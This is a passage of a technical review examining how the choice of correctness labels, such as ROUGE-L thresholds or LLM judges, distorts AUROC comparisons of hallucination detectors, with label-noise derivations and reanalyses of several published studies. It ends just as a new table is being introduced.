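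With these more specific rules, the judge agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of single-answer questions, 99.3% of multi-answer questions and 100% of ambiguous ones. Because the annotator followed the same guidelines as the judge, this agreement shows that the judge applied the rules as a person would, but not that other researchers would choose those rules. The check also used only one annotator, so it can't show how often two people would have agreed.

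### Faulty reference answers

A judge can also go wrong because the dataset does. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and found obvious labelling problems in most of them:

- One question asks what kodkod, margay, oncilla and caracal are all types of. The reference is "(Wild) at", apparently a damaged copy of "Wild cat".
- Another asks which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*. The reference is "Sutherland", but its listed alternatives include "County of Sutherland" and other names for the Scottish district.
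- A third asks who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year", without saying which year.
- A fourth reads only "A Tale of Two Cities?", and the expected answer is Charles Dickens.

If a model answers "wild cats" to the question about the kodkod, a judge that follows the reference literally will reject the answer, while one that recognises that the reference text is damaged will accept it. A literal judge might also accept "County of Sutherland" as the name of an actor.

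The researchers picked these 15 questions because the judges disagreed about them, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common faulty references are in TriviaQA. But disagreement between judges can help find faulty references. *CulturalRiddles* offers similar evidence with human labels. When its two judges disagreed about an answer, two people also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the judges agreed.

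### Mistakes and different standards

Judges sometimes disagree because one of them makes a mistake. For example, one question in *The Illusion of Progress* asks how many episodes season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* has. The reference is "24 episodes" and the model answered "23 episodes", so a judge that accepted the answer would be wrong under either prompt. Judges do make such errors. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, most discrepancies in low-agreement cases seemed to come from judges matching keywords superficially or being too lenient.

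Other differences reflect a legitimate disagreement about what counts as correct. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on questions about statutes, found that its judge might reject an underspecified answer that was consistent with the facts, while a human rater would accept it. For example, if the reference gives a deadline of "30 days after written notice", the answer "30 days" is true but incomplete. Whether it is good enough depends on what the user needs, so using a better judge model can't resolve the disagreement.

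Agreement between people gives some idea of which explanation applies. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. The paper concludes that variation between annotators is unlikely to explain a substantial gap between judges and people. But on 150 SimpleQA answers from Santilli and colleagues, two sets of human labels agreed with a kappa of only 0.60. Their judge matched one set of human labels perfectly on these answers and another with a kappa of 0.70. The judge's labels were the same in both comparisons, so its apparent accuracy depended on whose labels were used as the standard.

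### Agreement with people

Santilli and colleagues' judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with the equivalence prompt, agreed with the four sets of human labels about as well as those sets agreed with each other. Across all 450 answers, its kappa with the human sets was 0.80 to 0.85.

The judge was less consistent on individual datasets. On TriviaQA, its kappa was 0.81 and 0.84 with two of the human sets but 0.68 with the other two, while kappa between any two human sets was at least 0.75. On NQ-Open, it ranged from 0.75 to 0.80, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 between people. With 150 answers per dataset, these gaps could be partly due to chance.

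The judge and the annotators both assessed whether an answer meant the same as the reference, so high agreement shows only that the judge compares texts much as people do.

### The human study in *The Illusion of Progress*

*The Illusion of Progress* compared its judge and ROUGE-L with human labels on 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. Three annotators labelled each answer, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.799. The table shows how well the judge and ROUGE-L matched the annotators' consensus. Precision and recall are for detecting answers that the annotators called wrong.

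| Rule | Precision | Recall | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

The paper describes these results inconsistently. According to its abstract, ROUGE has high recall and extremely low precision, which matches the table. But the discussion of the human study states the opposite, that ROUGE "exhibits high precision but fails to detect many hallucinations".

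The numbers themselves settle the matter. Assuming that the agreement figures are kappas, all the published values fit the following counts:

| | Judge | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| People say wrong, rule says wrong | 67 | 67 |
| People say wrong, rule says correct | 3 | 3 |
| People say correct, rule says wrong | 24 | 100 |
| People say correct, rule says correct | 106 | 30 |

ROUGE-L labels 167 of the 200 answers as incorrect, which is consistent with its low acceptance rate across all of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. It errs mainly by rejecting correct answers, 100 of the 130 in this sample, and accepts few incorrect ones.

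The researchers enriched the sample with answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these are not population rates. An appendix describes the sample as a set of such disagreements, but this can't be literally true. The two rules each caught 67 of the 70 wrong answers, so they must have agreed on at least 64 of those. The counts allow between 76 and 130 disagreements in total.

The mix of answers strongly affects precision. If the researchers had added 200 answers that people, ROUGE and the judge all labelled wrong, the judge's precision would have risen from 0.74 to 0.92, and ROUGE's from 0.40 to 0.73. The study was designed to test which rule is right when the two conflict, and it is good evidence that the judge usually is. But we can't use it to estimate how often either rule is wrong on a typical dataset.

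### Where judges' errors fall

The table compares the agreement figures from four studies. The value of 0.74 for *Beyond Case Law* follows from its published counts.

| Study | Answers | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santilli and colleagues | short factual answers | 0.80–0.85 | 0.83–0.86 |
| *The Illusion of Progress* | NQ-Open, enriched with conflicts | 0.72 | 0.80 |
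| *CulturalRiddles* | riddles | 0.79–0.81 | 0.80 |
| *Beyond Case Law* | questions about statutes | 0.74 | 0.88 |

Judges come close to human agreement in two of the four studies but fall clearly short of it on the statutes. The gap in *The Illusion of Progress* is harder to interpret because the paper's sample is unusual.

In three of these studies, the judges' errors also lean toward rejecting correct answers. The judge in *The Illusion of Progress* rejected 18% of the answers that people called correct but accepted only 4% of those they called wrong. In *Beyond Case Law*, the corresponding shares were 15% and 3%, so the tested model's accuracy was 62% according to the judge and 72% according to people. In *CulturalRiddles*, individual judges rejected about 5% of the answers that people labelled simply correct, but 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the reference. The overall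 kappa between judges and people in that study was as high as the kappa between people, so it did not reveal this weakness.

The judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of these errors, so a second judge would not have exposed most of them. Disagreement between judges is a useful sign that an answer is hard to label, but agreement is weaker evidence that the label is right.

In the study by Santilli and colleagues, AlignScore's labels agreed with people slightly better than the prompted judge's did. But when Ielanskyi and colleagues compared how different correctness functions rank the detectors, AlignScore always formed its own cluster. They used the smaller version of the model with default settings, and suggest that adjustments might bring it closer to the others. The two studies also used different answers, so it's unclear whether AlignScore itself or the set-up made its rankings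 differ.

Ielanskyi and colleagues cite *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) for the general point that even high agreement with human annotators may not be enough to remove a judge's bias from an evaluation. Kappa measures how often a judge disagrees with human annotators, but not which answers they disagree on. If a judge wrongly rejects five answers in a hundred, and all five are correct but unusually worded, each error will raise the measured performance of any detector that treats unusual wording as a sign of hallucination.

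## When do labelling errors reverse a comparison?

Some labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's score among answers of the same true correctness. These independent errors make every useful detector look worse but don't favour one detector over another. Score-dependent errors, which do correlate with the score among such answers, can make a useless detector rank above a good one.

### Errors unrelated to the score

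Two numbers describe the errors in a set of labels:

- a is the share of answers labelled incorrect that are in truth correct.
- b is the share of answers labelled correct that are in truth incorrect.

The measured AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen answer labelled incorrect has a higher detector score than a randomly chosen answer labelled correct. Either label can be wrong, so there are four kinds of pair. Let A be the true AUROC.

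| Labelled incorrect, in truth | Labelled correct, in truth | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| incorrect | correct | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| incorrect | incorrect | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| correct | correct | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| correct | incorrect | ab | 1 − A |

The last column assumes that the errors are independent, so mislabelled correct answers have the same distribution of scores as other correct answers. Either of two correct answers is then equally likely to score higher, and the same is true of two incorrect ones. In the last row both labels are wrong, so the detector gets credit exactly when it orders the pair wrongly.

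Multiplying the last two columns and adding the rows gives:

observed AUROC = (1 − a)(1 − b)A + 0.5[(1 − a)b + a(1 − b)] + ab(1 − A)

The terms containing A add up to (1 − a − b)A, and the rest add up to (a + b)/2. The equation therefore simplifies to:

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

The factor 1 − a − b depends only on the labels, so it is the same for every detector tested on the same answers. If a + b is below 1, the better detector still has the higher expected AUROC, but the gap between any two detectors is multiplied by this factor. If a + b equals 1, both labelled groups contain the same mix of correct and incorrect answers, and every detector has an expected AUROC of 0.5. If a + b is above 1, the order reverses, but swapping the labels would restore it. A detector with no skill has an expected AUROC of 0.5 in all three cases.

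### The same equation in earlier work

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved this result in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, while studying how to train classifiers on faulty labels. Their proof starts from the balanced error, the average of the false-alarm rate and the share of positives missed at one cut-off. Label errors shrink its distance from 0.5 by the same factor. The result for AUROC follows because AUROC can be written as an average of balanced errors over many cut-offs. They credit Blum and Mitchell (1998) with the balanced-error result for randomly flipped labels.

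They also present evidence that balanced error and AUROC are essentially the only measures that can be optimised without knowing a and b. An evaluator who reports the area under the precision-recall curve therefore can't assume that independent errors preserve the detectors' ranking.

Santilli and colleagues derive the four-part sum again for uncertainty estimates. They define TPR as the share of answers labelled correct that are truly correct, whereas it usually means the share of truly correct answers that a rule labels correct. Their TPR is therefore 1 − b and their TNR is 1 − a. They require TPR × TNR to exceed FPR × FNR, which here means (1 − a)(1 − b) > ab, or a + b < 1. In their main text they call the measured AUROC "noisy but unbiased" under independent errors, but in their appendix they describe it as biased toward 0.5. The appendix is correct, since these errors bias the AUROC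 values but not the order of the detectors.

Ielanskyi and colleagues start from a probability p that each label is flipped, and get:

observed AUROC = (1 − 2p)A + p

This is the same equation with a = b = p. But a flip rate equals a and b only if half of the answers are truly incorrect, as their derivation assumes. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, reach a matching result for balanced classes, in which e random errors among N labels shift AUROC by about (e/N) × |2A − 1|. With 100 errors in 1,000 labels, a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.74 under either formula. They add that the worst-case shift from non-random errors remains large.

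### When wrong answers are rare

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and the correctness function flips 10% of the labels at random. It labels 20 of the wrong answers correct and 80 of the correct answers incorrect. In total it labels 260 answers incorrect, 80 of them mistakenly, so a = 80/260, or 0.308. It labels the other 740 correct, 20 of them mistakenly, so b = 20/740, or 0.027. The factor 1 − a − b is therefore 0.665, compared with the 0.8 that 1 − 2p would give.

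Two detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75 would then appear at 0.70 and 0.67. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Labels flipped | a | b | Factor | 0.80 appears as | 0.75 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 10% | 0.308 | 0.027 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.679 | 0.006 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
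| 40 | 5% | 0.558 | 0.002 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

A given flip rate distorts the comparison more when the model is more accurate, because correct answers mislabelled as incorrect start to outnumber the real errors. The last row is plausible. In the experiments of Ielanskyi and colleagues, the judges marked 95.9% of Qwen2.5 32B's answers to the answerable SQuAD questions as correct. If a judge were right 95% of the time on that dataset, more than half of the answers it labelled incorrect could be correct.

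Chance error in AUROC is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so a gap 0.665 times as large takes about 1/0.665², or 2.3, times as many answers to detect. In the example with 200 wrong answers, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.02 by a standard approximation, with or without the flips. If the chance errors of the two detectors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between their AUROCs is also about 0.02. The worse detector would then have the higher AUROC in under 1% of datasets with perfect labels and in about 5% of datasets with flipped labels.

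Even independent errors can reverse a single comparison by chance. Ielanskyi and colleagues make a related point about judges that sample their verdicts. If an evaluator runs such a judge only once, its random errors remain in the labels of particular answers, and some detectors will happen to score those mislabelled answers higher than other detectors do.

### What kappa says about the shrinkage

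If a rule labels as many answers incorrect as people do, and the human labels are taken as the truth, the factor 1 − a − b equals Cohen's kappa. The judge used by Santilli and colleagues had a kappa of 0.80 to 0.85 with their annotators. If its errors were independent and it labelled about as many answers incorrect as the annotators did, a true gap of 0.05 would appear as roughly 0.04.

The two numbers diverge when the rule labels far more answers incorrect than people do. The counts from the human study in *The Illusion of Progress* give a factor of 0.71 for the judge, which was wrong on 24 of the 91 answers it labelled incorrect and 3 of the 109 it labelled correct. The factor for ROUGE-L is 0.31, because it was wrong on 100 of 167 labelled incorrect and 3 of 33 labelled correct. If the errors were independent, a gap of 0.05 would shrink to 0.035 under the judge and 0.015 under ROUGE-L.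 The sample over-represents answers on which the two rules conflict, so both factors are probably too low for ordinary NQ-Open answers.

### Comparisons across papers

The order is guaranteed to survive only if both detectors are scored against the same labels. Suppose one paper tests a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 using labels with a factor of 0.665, and reports 0.70. Another tests a detector with a true AUROC of 0.75 using cleaner labels with a factor of 0.9, and reports 0.73. Comparing the reported numbers ranks the worse detector first, even though the labelling errors in both papers are independent.

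An evaluator could in principle recover the true distance from 0.5 by dividing the observed distance by the factor. But Menon and colleagues point out that a and b generally can't be identified from the faulty labels alone, so the evaluator needs further assumptions or some human labels to estimate them.

### Errors that depend on the score

Labelling errors have to be independent of each detector's scores. One could check this for a given detector by taking only the answers that people call correct and seeing whether it gives higher scores to those the rule rejected. If the errors are independent of its scores, the rejected and accepted answers should get similar scores.

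Length offers a simple case where they don't. Suppose there are 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and half of each group are long. The correctness function labels every wrong answer incorrect, but it also rejects every long correct answer:

| Answers | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| wrong, long | 50 | incorrect |
| wrong, short | 50 | incorrect |
| correct, long | 50 | incorrect |
| correct, short | 50 | correct |

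A detector that reads only the length of an answer and scores long answers higher has a true AUROC of 0.5 here, because correct and wrong answers are equally often long. But 100 of the 150 answers labelled incorrect are long, while all 50 labelled correct are short. Each of those 100 long answers scores higher than every answer labelled correct. The other 50 answers labelled incorrect are short, so they tie with the answers labelled correct, and ties count as half. The measured AUROC is therefore (100 + 25)/150, or 0.83.

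For a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 and scores unrelated to length, the same errors are independent, with a = 1/3 and b = 0. Its measured AUROC is 0.5 + (2/3) × 0.3 = 0.70, which is lower than that of the detector whose scores carry no information about correctness.

A third detector combines the two by ranking all long answers above all short ones and using the second detector's order within each length. Its measured performance is better than the second detector's, but its true performance is worse, because half of all pairs of a wrong and a correct answer differ in length, and it ranks those pairs by length alone.

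| Detector | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| length only | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| length-blind | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| length first, then the length-blind score | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The comparison can reverse even if the rule accepts some long correct answers. The combined detector overtakes the length-blind one once the rule rejects about 46% of long correct answers, and the length-only detector does so at 75%. Real rules can be that strict. *The Illusion of Progress* found that Mistral's answers of over 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 on ROUGE-L, whether or not they were correct.

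The bias can also lower a detector's measured AUROC. In this example, a detector that rated short answers as more likely to be hallucinated would have a true AUROC of 0.5 but a measured one of 0.17.

### Two formal accounts of score-dependent error

Ielanskyi and colleagues split the measured AUROC into the detector's AUROC on correctly labelled answers, its AUROC on mislabelled answers, which counts in reverse, and a remainder from pairs with one answer of each kind. How much labelling errors distort the measured AUROC therefore depends on how many labels are wrong and how differently the detector ranks the two groups.

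This is a useful approach, but the formula from Ielanskyi and colleagues sets the detector's win rate on mixed pairs to 0.5 "by symmetry". That holds when mislabelled answers score like other answers of the same true correctness, which they don't when labelling errors depend on the score. In the length example, the mixed pairs match a long correct answer with a short correct one, and the length-only detector wins all of them. The formula would give 0.67 for this detector instead of 0.83. Ielanskyi and colleagues checked the formula on synthetic random data, which can't reveal the problem if the mislabelled answers were chosen at random.

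Santilli and colleagues conclude that if a rule is more likely to accept a wrong answer when the detector is confident, the measured AUROC will be higher than the true one. This leaves out the shrinkage toward 0.5, which happens at the same time. Suppose a = b = 0.1 and the true AUROC is 0.90. Independent errors would lower the measured value to 0.82. If the errors favour the detector a little, so that the four probabilities in the first table rise from 0.90, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.10 to 0.91, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.20, the measured value is about 0.85. The detector has gained relative to its rivals, even though its measured AUROC is still below 0.90. A measured AUROC below the true one therefore doesn't rule out favourable bias.

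### Five errors in 200 labels

The length example depends on an inaccurate correctness function, but even a very accurate one can reverse a comparison if its few errors fall on answers that the detectors rank differently.

Suppose there are again 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, and the judge makes only five mistakes, all rejections of correct but unusually worded answers. Its kappa with the true labels is 0.95, higher than the agreement between two people in any of the human studies of short answers described earlier. Detector X treats unusual wording as a sign of hallucination and gives those five answers its highest scores, while detector Y gives them its lowest. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.80 on the other 195 answers.

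Y is better under the true labels, but X scores higher under the judge's. X misranks every pair that includes one of the five answers, so its true AUROC is 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.76. Y ranks all of those pairs correctly and scores 0.81. The judge's labels move the five answers to the incorrect group, which then has 105 members. X now gets full credit for ranking them at the top and scores (100 × 0.80 + 5)/105, or 0.81. Y gets no credit for them and scores 80/105, or 0.76.

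This arrangement is extreme because real detectors would rarely place all five answers at opposite ends. But many published leads are far smaller than 0.05, and a much less extreme arrangement would be enough to reverse them.

### What can make the errors depend on the score

A detector normally doesn't use the label, and the correctness function doesn't use the detector's score. Santilli and colleagues conclude that any correlation between the label and the score must come from something in the question or the answer that affects both. They argue that this holds for any shared influence but demonstrate it only for length.

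Sequence probability and ROUGE-L F1 both tend to fall as an answer gets longer, so length can cause a correct answer to be both scored as uncertain by the detector and labelled incorrect. Santilli and colleagues tested answer length as a detector. It did about as well as real detectors when word overlap or embeddings supplied the labels, but came last when a judge supplied them. Length could not have caught up with the other detectors this way if the labelling errors had been independent of the detectors' scores. *The Illusion of Progress* also finds that both ROUGE and several detectors correlate with length.

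**Rare wording.** If the reference is "heart attack" and the model answers "myocardial infarction", ROUGE-L rejects the answer because it shares no words with the reference, and a detector based on token probabilities may give it a high score because the words are less common. Santilli and colleagues propose this as a possible shared cause and leave it to future work. They also conjecture that vocabulary or writing style might influence both a judge and a detector that asks the model to state its own confidence.

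A detector can ask a language model whether an answer is true, and the evaluation can use the same model to judge whether the answer is correct. If the model tends to classify a false answer as true, the detector will give it a low hallucination score and the judge may accept it. The evaluation then counts the detector's mistake as a success. Santilli and colleagues expect this to inflate the detector's result, though only slightly when the judge makes few errors. A reference answer should also help, because the judge can then compare two texts and rely less on what the model learned in training.

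Santilli and colleagues don't measure this effect, so it remains a conjecture. A direct test would evaluate the same detector twice, once with its own model as the judge and once with an unrelated model.

Shared training data could have a similar effect without a shared model. Semantic entropy uses an entailment model to group answers, and AlignScore was trained partly on entailment data, so the two might make errors on the same paraphrases, though this is only a guess.

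Labelling errors can favour a probe that is trained and tested on labels from the same correctness function. A probe learns to predict whatever labels it is trained on. If the errors in those labels follow a pattern that is detectable in the hidden states, the probe can learn that pattern too, which will raise its test score. Testing on new questions doesn't remove this advantage, because the correctness function makes the same kind of error on them.

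In the length example, every long answer is labelled "incorrect", so a probe trained on such labels would learn to rank long answers first. It would behave like the combined detector, with a measured AUROC of 0.93 and a true AUROC of 0.65.

Independent errors are much less harmful in training. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits the 2015 work with first showing that optimising AUROC on corrupted labels has the same best solution as optimising it on clean ones. With enough data, a probe trained on randomly flipped labels can still learn the right order. This guarantee needs more assumptions when the error rate varies from answer to answer. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) assumes, for example, that the flip rates for correct and incorrect labels add up to less than 1 for every input. The length example breaks this condition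 because the rates for long answers are 1 and 0.

Experiments on training labels support the same conclusion. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with human-checked test labels and four sets of noisy training labels, some with random errors and some with errors that depend on the example. They report that the example-dependent errors significantly hinder detection, unlike the random ones.

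Santilli and colleagues provide empirical evidence from their two probes. The table gives the rank correlation between each probe's confidence and the labels or scores from four correctness functions.

| Probe trained on | ROUGE-L F1, 0.5 | ROUGE-L recall, 1.0 | AlignScore, 0.5 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L labels | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Judge's labels | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Each probe does best on the kind of label it was trained on, so an evaluator using ROUGE-L F1 would prefer the first probe and one using the judge would prefer the second. The paper's figures describe the first probe's training labels as ROUGE-L F1 above 0.5, but its appendix describes them as ROUGE-L recall. The correlations fit F1 better, because a probe trained on recall should not have zero correlation with recall.

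However, the judge-trained probe's result deserves more trust. That probe also does fairly well under AlignScore and ROUGE-L recall, the two other functions that agreed best with the annotators, so much of what it learnt probably concerns correctness. The ROUGE-trained probe's scores are almost unrelated to the labels from the judge, AlignScore or ROUGE-L recall, but it strongly tends to rate long answers as incorrect. Its good result under ROUGE-L F1 seems to come mostly from learning that function's labelling errors.

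## How far do published results move when the labels change?

Three studies from 2025 scored the same answers with the same detectors under several correctness functions. They used different models, datasets and detectors:

| | *The Illusion of Progress* | Santilli and colleagues | Ielanskyi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Falcon 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, two versions of Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Phi-3.5, Qwen2.5 32B |
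| Datasets | NQ-Open, TriviaQA, SQuAD without its passages | NQ-Open, TriviaQA, SimpleQA, SQuAD with its passages | TriviaQA, SQuAD with its passages, CoQA (conversations about a passage) |
| Detectors | six, plus three measures of length | eight, plus two measures of length | twelve, plus two measures of length |
| Labels | ROUGE-L F1 at 0.3, GPT-4o-mini as judge | seven correctness functions in eleven settings | ROUGE and BLEU variants, several judges |

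### Replacing ROUGE-L with a judge

The largest changes in *The Illusion of Progress* come from Mistral's answers to NQ-Open when the prompt contains no worked examples. The table includes LogDet, a detector not described earlier, which computes the log-determinant of the covariance matrix of a single answer's hidden states.

| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE-L labels | AUROC, judge's labels | Change | Rank |
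|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | −0.247 | 1 → 2 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | −0.204 | 2 → 3 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | −0.268 | 3 → 5 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | −0.107 | 4 → 1 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | −0.073 | 5 → 4 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | −0.120 | 6 → 6 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first even though its AUROC falls, because the AUROCs of the three detectors above it fall about twice as much or more. Without worked examples, semantic entropy also ranks first among the six detectors in all six combinations of model and dataset under the judge's labels, but in only one under ROUGE-L's.

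With ROUGE-L labels alone, eRank would have looked like the best method on this dataset by 0.05. The paper presents this case as an example of how such labels can mislead detector developers.

A stronger judge would probably have changed few labels. GPT-4.1's labels agreed with GPT-4o-mini's at a kappa of 0.88 on NQ-Open, 0.85 on SQuAD and 0.94 on TriviaQA. This agreement is high enough to trust the large changes in the table, but not the order of eRank and EigenScore, which are only 0.009 apart when the judge's labels are used.

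### The 45.9% drop

The abstract of *The Illusion of Progress* reports performance drops of up to 45.9%. This figure is for perplexity in the table above, where AUROC falls by 0.268. The paper divides this fall by the lower value, 0.584. Dividing by the starting value, as is usual for a percentage drop, gives 31.5%. The main AUROC table is the same in the August 2025 preprint and the version published at EMNLP, so the difference between 45.9% and 31.5% comes only from the denominator.

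The paper calculates percentage declines with two different denominators. It reports eRank's average decline on Llama's answers as 20.2% in one table and 16.7% in another, although both tables give the same average AUROCs, 0.765 and 0.638.

Neither percentage is easy to interpret, because random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 rather than 0. Perplexity's advantage over chance shrinks from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of 76%. The change in AUROC points is easier to compare across detectors.

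### When the judge's labels raise the score

In the paper's tests without worked examples, AUROC rises under the judge in eight of the 36 combinations of detector, model and dataset, although the paper concludes that the judge exposes steep drops across all methods. Seven of the eight increases are on Llama's answers. Length-normalised entropy gains 0.05 to 0.08 on all three datasets for Llama, and semantic entropy rises from 0.769 to 0.832 on TriviaQA.

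If ROUGE-L's errors were unrelated to a detector's scores and only pulled its AUROC toward 0.5, we should expect the AUROC to rise when the labels change. A large fall suggests that those errors favoured the detector.

The researchers repeated the comparison with five worked examples in the prompt, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Models then give shorter answers, and ROUGE-L accepts more of the correct ones. The table shows the share of answers that each rule accepts and the average absolute change in AUROC across the six detectors.

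| Model and dataset | No examples: accepted by ROUGE-L / judge | Average change | With examples: accepted by ROUGE-L / judge | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | 24% / 43% | 0.08 | 28% / 29% | 0.04 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 20% / 25% | 0.05 | 22% / 18% | 0.03 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 59% / 71% | 0.06 | 64% / 69% | 0.03 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 8% / 39% | 0.17 | 21% / 36% | 0.11 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 6% / 25% | 0.06 | 16% / 23% | 0.10 |
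| Mistral, TriviaQA | 29% / 65% | 0.14 | 54% / 70% | 0.05 |

The results generally change most where the two rules accept very different numbers of answers. Mistral on SQuAD is the exception, and two of its zero-shot values look out of place. With ROUGE-L labels, perplexity and eRank have AUROCs of about 0.52 in that test, but at least 0.74 in every other test on Mistral's answers.

With worked examples, perplexity is the best detector on Llama's answers to NQ-Open and SQuAD, whether the labels come from ROUGE-L or the judge. On Mistral's answers, the best detector still depends on the labels. eRank leads on all three datasets under ROUGE-L, and semantic entropy leads on all three under the judge. Worked examples therefore reduce the problem but don't reliably remove it.

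Replacing ROUGE with another automatic score would not have solved the problem either. The researchers tested how well five scores, without a threshold, separate the answers that the judge accepts from those it rejects. On Mistral's answers without worked examples, ROUGE did best, with an average AUROC of 0.83. SummaC and UniEval, two models built to evaluate generated text, reached 0.78 and 0.71, BERTScore 0.73, and BLEU 0.68. ROUGE also came first on Llama's answers. This suggests that much of the problem comes from the 0.3 threshold, since ROUGE ranks the answers fairly well without one.

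### Eight methods under eleven sets of labels

Santilli and colleagues averaged each method's AUROC over four models and four datasets, separately for each correctness function and threshold. The ranking of the methods changed with the labels. It was steadier across ROUGE-L recall, AlignScore and the prompted judge, the three correctness functions that agreed best with human annotators.

Their rank correlations show what drives the changes. The table gives these correlations for the six methods that need no training. Each number compares a method's confidence (the reverse of its hallucination score) with answer length or one set of labels. A positive correlation with the labels means the method is more confident about answers labelled correct. Naive entropy is the entropy over sampled answers without grouping them by meaning, and mean token entropy averages the model's uncertainty about each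 next token.

| Method | Answer length | ROUGE-L F1, 0.5 | ROUGE-L recall, 1.0 | AlignScore, 0.5 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | −0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Perplexity | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Naive entropy | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
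| Semantic entropy, not normalised | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Sequence probability and perplexity use the same token probabilities and differ only in whether they average over the length of the answer. Yet with labels from ROUGE-L F1, sequence probability ranks first and perplexity ranks last, below chance. With the judge's labels, perplexity does slightly better than sequence probability.

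Almost none of these full-sentence answers count as correct at a threshold of 0.5, so that column alone would be weak evidence. But the gap is just as large at thresholds of 0.3 (0.5 against −0.2) and 0.1 (0.7 against 0.0). The values are rounded to one decimal, and most differences within the last three columns are only 0.1 or 0.2, so those columns support only a rough ordering.

Santilli and colleagues suggest that the same effect may explain why sequence probability ranked so high in LM-Polygraph, a 2023 benchmark of uncertainty methods.

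The other two of the eight methods are probes, which also depend on their training labels. In TRIVIA+, the 2026 benchmark by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, only the training labels are noisy, so a lower score means the detector has learnt less. In the comparisons above, the detector stays the same and only its measured performance changes. The TRIVIA+ results therefore don't directly show how test labels affect methods such as semantic entropy.

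### Which direction counts as a warning?

Switching from ROUGE-L F1 to the judge improves perplexity's measured performance as a detector in the study by Santilli and colleagues but sharply reduces it on Mistral's answers in *The Illusion of Progress*, even though both studies include the same version of Mistral.

One explanation is that the two studies use perplexity in opposite directions. High perplexity is normally treated as a sign of hallucination. In *The Illusion of Progress*, perplexity on Mistral's answers has a correlation of −0.42 with length, so long answers tend to have low perplexity. ROUGE-L mostly rejects long answers. We would therefore expect perplexity to have an AUROC below 0.5 under ROUGE-L's labels, as it does for Santilli and colleagues, but the paper reports 0.852. That value makes more sense if *The Illusion of Progress* treated low perplexity as the sign of hallucination.

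None of the 216 AUROCs in the full tables, excluding averages, is below 0.5, although twelve are within 0.02 of it. We would see this pattern if the researchers had chosen the direction of each score separately for each result so that the AUROC was always at least 0.5.

If so, perplexity's 0.852 under ROUGE-L would be 0.148 in the usual direction, and its 0.584 under the judge could be either 0.584 or 0.416. The drop that the abstract highlights would then be a rise for anyone who uses perplexity in the usual direction. This is an inference from the published numbers, and confirming it would require the code. The falls for semantic entropy and EigenScore are less doubtful, because both measures rise with length on Mistral's answers and so should score well under ROUGE-L in their usual direction.

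The paper's precision-recall areas raise a similar doubt. ROUGE-L labels 92% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers incorrect when the prompt has no examples. At that rate, even the worst possible ranking would have an area of about 0.78. The paper reports 0.664 for perplexity and 0.658 for eRank, which are too low to be areas for finding incorrect answers. Its claim that precision-recall areas drop even more than AUROC is therefore hard to use, and part of the drop would occur even with random scores.

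### Choosing the labels that flatter a method

Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much a researcher could gain by choosing the correctness function after seeing the results. As a reference, they ranked the methods by their average performance over several judges and counted how often each method finished in the top three. Then, for each method, they searched for the correctness function and settings that most improved its ranking, and counted its top-three finishes again.

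The table lists ten of the fourteen scores. Four need a short explanation:

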